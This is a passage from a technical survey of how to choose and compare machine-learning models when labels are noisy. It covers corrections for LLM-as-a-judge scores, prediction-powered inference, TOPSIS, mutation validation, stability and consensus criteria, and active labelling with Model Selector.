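When λ is 1, this is the difference estimator, and when λ is 0, it uses only the clean sample. The best value in the example is about 0.64. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the general method, prediction-powered inference, to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, and the adjustable version, PPI++, to 2024.

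The clean sample must be random. If the expert instead checked the 2,000 most suspicious photographs, and these included all 330 labels that wrongly favour the worse model, the average correction would be 33 points and the developer would estimate a 32-point lead for the better model.

The expert needs to check only about 200 of the 2,000 photographs, because G − g is zero wherever the models agree. But the whole collection contains only about 2,200 disagreements, and a developer who can check them all does not need an estimator. The method is more useful when there are too many disagreements to check, or when models write free-form answers and almost never give identical ones.

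### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model judge whether written answers are right, which makes its verdicts a kind of noisy label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A model that is always wrong would score 30% with this judge, and one that is right half the time would score 60%. The proposed correction, known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

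true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)/J

J is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 0.6 here. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. This method is backward correction for two classes, and it becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

If a developer uses the same J and acceptance rates for two models, the correction can widen the gap between their scores but cannot reverse their order. The order is then wrong whenever the judge's errors favour the worse model strongly enough. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case when comparing two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was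 the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

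In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same rates for both models increased a false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate rates removed most of the bias, but dividing by such a small J made the result useless.

PPI++ put the right model first but overstated its lead, and the interval did not include the true value. Doubling the number of human labels did not fix this, and a second judge gave similar estimates. One possible explanation is an unlucky sample of human-labelled answers, which would have affected all of these results. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before relying on any correction, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models.

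PPI++ gives the judge less weight when J is low, so it relies more on the human labels instead of dividing by a number near zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Prediction-powered inference takes more human work, however, because each new model generally needs its own sample of human-labelled answers. With the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them if they are the same for every model.

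*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to ranking evaluation, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses it to compare automatic metrics by how much human labelling they save. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends it to rankings based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. Most earlier versions assume that tasks and model pairs are chosen independently of previous votes. This assumption fails when an evaluator collects more votes on the closest contests, so the paper develops a version that remains valid in that case.

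## Selection rules that look beyond one holdout score

Correcting a noisy score requires outside knowledge of the label errors. A developer who lacks it can use other evidence about the models, such as their accuracy on the training set, their size, or how much their predictions change when they are trained on different examples. Some selection rules based on this evidence need no holdout labels.

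### Several criteria at once

Farias and colleagues, whose 100-example illustration appears at the start, argue against choosing a model by any single score. In their setup, the validation set determines when training stops, and the holdout set is for choosing among the finished networks. Each set of examples has its own errors, so a model that does well on the training, validation and holdout sets has probably learned what the sets have in common. The researchers also favour small networks and networks that trained for many epochs, since a very early stop can mean that training went badly.

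They combine these criteria with TOPSIS, a ranking method from decision analysis:

1. Note the best and worst value of each criterion. The best values together describe an ideal model, and the worst values describe its opposite.
2. Treat the criteria as coordinates, and measure each candidate's distance from both of these imaginary models.
3. Divide the distance from the worst model by the sum of the two distances.
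4. Choose the candidate with the highest result.

Selection here favours models with high training accuracy, which is risky when training labels are wrong. Suppose a two-class task has 20% symmetric label noise in every set.

| Network | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Holdout accuracy | True accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises its training labels | 100% | 72% | 72% | 86.7% |
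| Has learned the pattern | 78% | 78% | 78% | 96.7% |

The holdout score alone ranks these networks correctly. With accuracies in percentage points, the memorising network is 8.5 points from the ideal and 22 from the worst model, so its TOPSIS score is 22/30.5, or 0.72, against 0.28 for the better network. If the developer first rescales each criterion from 0 to 1, the better network scores higher, at 0.59 to 0.41. The choice therefore depends on whether the criteria are rescaled, which has nothing to do with label noise.

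Farias and colleagues give an example that their own TOPSIS rule would get wrong. One network scores 99%, 94% and 92% on the training, validation and holdout sets, another scores 86%, 85% and 85%, and both score 85% on the test set. They consider the second network more robust because its scores are similar. But TOPSIS rewards high scores whether or not they are similar, so it would choose the first network, which is ahead on all three criteria.

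### The experiment with 5,600 networks

To test the rule, Farias and colleagues trained 5,600 small networks in each run, eight copies each of 700 designs. Each design had one hidden layer of 1 to 100 neurons and one of seven activation functions. They repeated this 18 times on each of 14 public datasets, most of which have fewer than 1,000 examples. In every run, one tenth of the dataset served as the test set and another tenth as the holdout set.

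| Networks | Average number of neurons | Holdout accuracy | Test accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,600 | 50.5 | 84.3% | 81.0% | 3.3 points |
| Highest holdout accuracy | 76 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 6.2 points |
| TOPSIS with the three accuracies | 76 | 91.5% | 85.4% | 6.1 points |
| TOPSIS with accuracies and size | 10 | 87.8% | 82.9% | 4.9 points |
| TOPSIS with accuracies, size and epochs | 11 | 87.7% | 83.0% | 4.7 points |

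The drop from 91.8% to 85.5% is weak evidence against choosing by holdout accuracy. About half of it must come from a harder test set, because the average network also lost 3.3 points without having been selected. Luck could account for roughly the other 2.9 points, given thousands of candidates and holdout sets that often had fewer than 100 examples. The network with the highest holdout accuracy was still 4.6 points better than the average network on the test set.

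TOPSIS with the three accuracies gave a test accuracy not significantly different from that of the simple rule. The networks it chose had slightly closer scores on the four sets, with the average difference falling from 3.94 to 3.84 points. Adding network size to the criteria gave much smaller networks but lowered test accuracy by 2.5 points. If the larger networks had ranked first mainly by fitting noise, a preference for small ones should have raised test accuracy.

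Farias and colleagues did not add label errors to these datasets or measure the errors already there. Their experiment therefore shows how selection inflates a score, but not whether TOPSIS protects against wrong labels. Most of the networks probably memorised little, because early stopping kept average training accuracy (83.6%) close to average validation accuracy (83.7%).

Using several holdout sets can reduce the effect of label errors that differ between them, but not of errors they share. In the earlier husky example, the overfitted model agrees with more of the labels in every set, so any combination of the scores ranks it first.

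### Mutation validation

Training accuracy is more informative if the developer knows how it changes when labels are wrong. In *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) change some of the training labels, retrain the model and compare its training accuracy before and after. This method, which uses no validation or test set, is called mutation validation, after the practice of inserting faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them.

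Suppose, for example, that 20% of the training labels in a two-class task are already wrong at random, 60% of the examples truly belong to the larger class, and the developer flips a random 20% of the recorded labels.

| Model | Training accuracy before | Training accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the true pattern | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Memorises every label | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
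| Always predicts the larger class | 56% | 53.6% | 2.4 points |

The memorising model fits every flipped label, so its training accuracy stays perfect. The model that has learned the pattern keeps making the same predictions, which now match fewer labels. A small drop in accuracy does not by itself identify memorisation, because a model that has learned almost nothing also shows a small drop, so the developer has to consider the original accuracy too.

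The study covered eight learning algorithms, 18 datasets and five types of hyperparameter tuning. Mutation validation recommended the right model in 92% of cases, compared with less than 60% for validation on held-out examples, and its choices varied less from run to run. These hit rates may overstate the practical difference, because picking a model that is a tenth of a point worse counts as a miss, just as picking a very bad one does. Zhang and colleagues call their study exploratory.

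The method assumes that a model which fits noise predicts worse. This is often true when a developer tunes the flexibility of a single algorithm, as in these tasks, but some algorithms memorise every label and still predict well.

### Models that memorise noise without repeating it

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares several learners that reproduce almost all of their noisy training labels. A learner is a training method with fixed settings, such as a random forest with 100 trees. In an artificial two-class task, the true class depends on one feature, and the other 16 are irrelevant. The noise rate is 10% or 20%, depending on the input. The table gives results for 4,096 training examples. Excess error is the error rate on new examples minus that of the best possible classifier, and disagreement is how often two copies of a learner trained on separate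 samples give different answers.

| Learner | Excess error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 points | 0.2% |
| Random forest | 0.5 points | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.3 points | 17.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.4 points | 29.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.0 points | 30.6% |

All five models match about 99.9% of their training labels, so training accuracy can't rank them. It would also be hard to rank them with mutation validation, because all five would fit the flipped labels too.

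The methods differ in how they handle new inputs. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong. Memorise-and-smooth, which Nikolaou designed for the demonstration, returns a memorised label only for inputs that appear in the training data. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature, so a few wrong labels rarely change the result. A random forest does something similar by averaging many trees.

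Nikolaou uses the term "expressed information" for the part of the training sample's influence that reaches new predictions. For a given input, it is the entropy of the predictions the learner would make if it were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample. It is zero if the learner always predicts "dog", 0.47 bits if it predicts "dog" 90% of the time and "wolf" 10%, and one bit if it predicts each equally often.

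A developer with one labelled dataset can estimate it with two copies:

1. Split the labelled data into two halves at random.
2. Train each learner once on each half.
3. Run both copies on the same unlabelled inputs and count how often they disagree.
4. Choose the learner with the fewest disagreements, and train it on all the data.

The rule ranks learners by how often, on average, they depart from their own most common prediction for an input. If that prediction is right for every learner and input, every departure is a mistake, so the learner that departs least often is the most accurate. Nikolaou proves that the ranking is exact under this condition if there are two classes, each input has only one possible true class and the label noise is symmetric.

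The halves must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, each example is in four of the five training sets. If a mislabelled example is the nearest neighbour of a new input, four of the five models predict its wrong label, and their agreement hides the error's influence.

### Stability against noisy validation

Nikolaou tested the rule in 225 cases, combining 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples, three kinds of artificial noise and five random seeds. The candidates were six learners designed to fit their training labels perfectly. The next table shows the average selection regret in percentage points, measured on correct labels, and the computing time relative to a single holdout split. "Stability" means choosing the learner with the fewest disagreements between two halves. The consensus criterion, explained below, extends this rule.

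| Rule | Symmetric | Class-conditional | Instance-dependent | All | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy holdout set | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| Stability | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Consensus criterion | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2.4 |

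Choosing a model at random would lose 8.5 points on average, so all the rules worked fairly well. Choosing by stability lost 0.81 points less than choosing by the noisy holdout set, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 1.22. Stability used the same two trained copies as two-fold cross-validation, which suggests that the copies' disagreements on unlabelled inputs were a better guide to the ranking than their matches with noisy labels. It was about as good as five-fold cross-validation and took a quarter of the computing time. Measuring stability with five overlapping folds raised the regret to 1.01 points, even though this used more models.

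Stability had one small advantage in this comparison, because Nikolaou counted the disagreements on the test inputs, without using their labels, and then measured regret on the same inputs. The holdout scores came from other examples.

### Why stability can favour underfitted models

A model that has learned nothing can be perfectly stable. Suppose 60% of emails are legitimate. If a filter labels every message "legitimate", copies trained on different halves of the data never disagree, but they are wrong 40% of the time. Now suppose a flexible filter's usual answer is right for every message, but it departs from that answer 10% of the time. It is wrong only 10% of the time, but its copies disagree on up to 18% of messages, so the stability rule would select the filter that labels everything legitimate.

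Nikolaou repeated the comparison with 19 candidates, including shallow trees and other rigid models. Selecting by stability alone now gave a regret of 7.48 points, compared with 3.26 for selecting by score on the noisy holdout set.

Removing every candidate that doesn't fit its training labels lowered the regret only to 4.57 points. With noisy labels, the best of the 19 was usually a learner that resisted fitting the errors, and this filter removed the best candidate in 85% of cases.

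The consensus criterion tries to detect underfitting without correct labels. It takes the most common prediction of each candidate's copies for every unlabelled input, then lets the candidates vote on the answer. For two classes, each candidate's score is

score = D × (1 − p) + (1 − D) × p

D is the share of inputs on which the candidate's usual prediction differs from the vote, and p is how often its copies depart from that usual prediction. If the vote is right everywhere and p is the same for every input, the score is the candidate's error rate, because a copy is wrong when it follows a wrong usual prediction or departs from a right one. In the email example, the useless filter would score 0.4 and the flexible one 0.1, so the flexible one would rank first.

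Nikolaou compared the rules on the 19 candidates in two settings. The first used five datasets, and every candidate trained 12 times on random halves of a pool, with new label errors each time. The second used the 15 datasets and five seeds, with a single set of noisy labels for each case. The table gives the average regret in points.

| Rule | Five datasets, 12 noisy samples | 15 datasets, one noisy sample |
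|---|---|---|
| Noisy holdout set | 2.19 | 3.26 |
| Noisy holdout set, corrected | 1.64 | – |
| Five-fold cross-validation | – | 1.96 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, corrected | – | 1.49 |
| Stability | 3.00 | 7.48 |
| Consensus criterion | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Holdout set with correct labels | 0.66 | – |

The corrected rules use backward correction with an estimated noise matrix. With 12 independent sets of noisy labels, the consensus criterion did nearly as well as selection on a holdout set with correct labels. But few developers have that many sets, and those who do could use them to clean the data. For example, a majority vote of five labels, each with a 20% error rate, is wrong only about 6% of the time.

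The averages in that column also give equal weight to full holdout sets of 113 to 359 examples and to sets of only 40. The difference was smaller with the full sets, where the noisy holdout lost 1.13 points and the consensus criterion lost 0.69. With one noisy sample, the more common situation, corrected cross-validation did best, and Nikolaou recommends it for a varied list of candidates.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

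The consensus criterion fails when most of the candidates are wrong about the same inputs. A candidate that gets these inputs right looks biased because it differs from the vote. In the husky example, if most candidates have learned to call huskies wolves, the criterion penalizes the robust model for correctly classifying the 5% of photographs that they get wrong.

Nikolaou tested the consensus criterion on artificial data, with candidates that included a group of similar models sharing a bias. The criterion's regret was 0.29 points when these models made up no more than a quarter of the candidates, and 4.9 points when they made up half. Giving each group of near-identical candidates a single vote reduced the 4.9 points to 0.93, but helped much less once the similar models made up two-thirds of the candidates.

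Asymmetric label noise can give all the candidates the same bias, even if their designs are quite different. Let ρ₀ be the probability that annotators label class 0 as class 1, and ρ₁ the probability that they label class 1 as class 0. A learner that fits the noisy labels as well as possible will predict class 1 only when its true probability is above

threshold = (0.5 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If the two rates are equal, the threshold is 50%, as it should be. In the earlier example of unreported spam, it is 83%, so every good learner lets through messages that are 70% likely to be spam. This mistake goes undetected because copies trained on different halves agree about these messages, and both the candidates' vote and the noisy holdout labels support their answer.

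When Nikolaou increased the share of class 0 examples labelled as class 1 from zero to 40%, the regret of the consensus criterion rose from 0.29 to 7.0 points. Choosing by noisy holdout labels worked at rates up to 30%, but its regret reached 5.1 points at 40%. Backward correction with the true noise matrix kept regret below 0.8 points at every rate.

Nikolaou therefore suggests a switch rule. The developer estimates the noise matrix by comparing each training example's recorded label with the majority prediction of the candidate models that did not train on that example. If the matrix is clearly asymmetric, the developer selects by corrected validation, and otherwise by the consensus criterion. With 12 noisy samples and full holdout sets, the switch rule reduced the regret from 0.69 to 0.60 points. With one noisy sample, it reduced the regret only from 2.20 to 2.17 points, partly because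 it detected only 49% of the class-conditional cases. The estimate also assumes that the majority is mostly right, so it is least reliable when the shared bias is large.

Nikolaou's experiments used small datasets and did not include large neural networks. All the label noise was artificial, and models may learn real annotators' errors more easily.

### Choosing among existing models with a few labels

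A developer choosing among models that others have trained can't always retrain them to measure their stability. The developer can instead treat the models' most common prediction for each example as the correct label and choose the model that agrees with these labels most often. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) tried this on 18 collections of classifiers in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. For tasks with many classes, they instead drew each label at random in proportion to the models' predictions. The next table shows, for some of the collections, how much less accurate the chosen model was than the best one.

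| Collection | Number of models | Range of accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoContext | 8 | 88% to 92% | 0.96 points |
| QQP | 101 | 8% to 85% | 1.08 points |
| ImageNet | 102 | 50% to 82% | 3.49 points |
| Drift | 9 | 25% to 60% | 13.78 points |
| RTE | 87 | 41% to 88% | 15.93 points |

For EmoContext, the loss is at most 4 points whichever model wins, because the models are so similar. The two largest losses are in collections with many weak models, whose votes can outweigh those of the good ones. Nikolaou's theory roughly reflects this risk, since it limits the share of inputs the vote gets wrong to twice the average share that the candidates' usual predictions get wrong. If that average is 40%, the limit is 80%, which guarantees very little.

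Okanovic and colleagues conclude that selecting the best model takes some real labels, and propose a method called Model Selector for deciding which examples to label. As in a comparison of two models, an example on which every candidate gives the same answer can't change the ranking. With 100 candidates, however, the list of disagreements may cover most of the data. Model Selector puts the most useful ones first:

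1. Give every model the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled example, calculate how much its label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, on average over the possible labels.
3. Have an annotator label the example with the largest expected reduction.
4. Multiply the probability of each model that got it right by 1 − ε and that of each model that got it wrong by ε, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.
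5. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out, then choose the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

ε represents the error rate of the best model, but values close to the real error rate worked badly. At an ε of 0.1, a single label multiplies by nine the probability of a model that was right relative to one that was wrong, so a few examples can decide the choice too early. At 0.45, the factor is only 1.2. The best values were between 0.36 and 0.50. Okanovic and colleagues found them through trial runs that used the models' consensus labels, and the results were within 0.01 of those from the true labels. The consensus labels were therefore good enough for tuning ε, though not for choosing the model.

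Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model every time. To find a model within one point of the best, it needed up to 72% fewer labels, but it needed no fewer on WNLI, a set of 71 sentence pairs, and 24% more on Drift. The ε selected for Drift in the rehearsal was 0.5. At that value, labels no longer change the probabilities, so the method amounts to random sampling.

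These tests treat the datasets' own labels as correct. With an unreliable annotator, each error would matter more than in a large random sample, because the method uses few labels, all on examples where the models disagree. A high ε limits a wrong label's influence on which examples are chosen next, but the label still counts in full when the developer compares accuracies at the end. The method therefore suits a few expert labels better than many careless ones. The labelled examples are also harder than average, so the selected model's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy on the whole dataset. A developer who needs that figure has to label a separate random sample.
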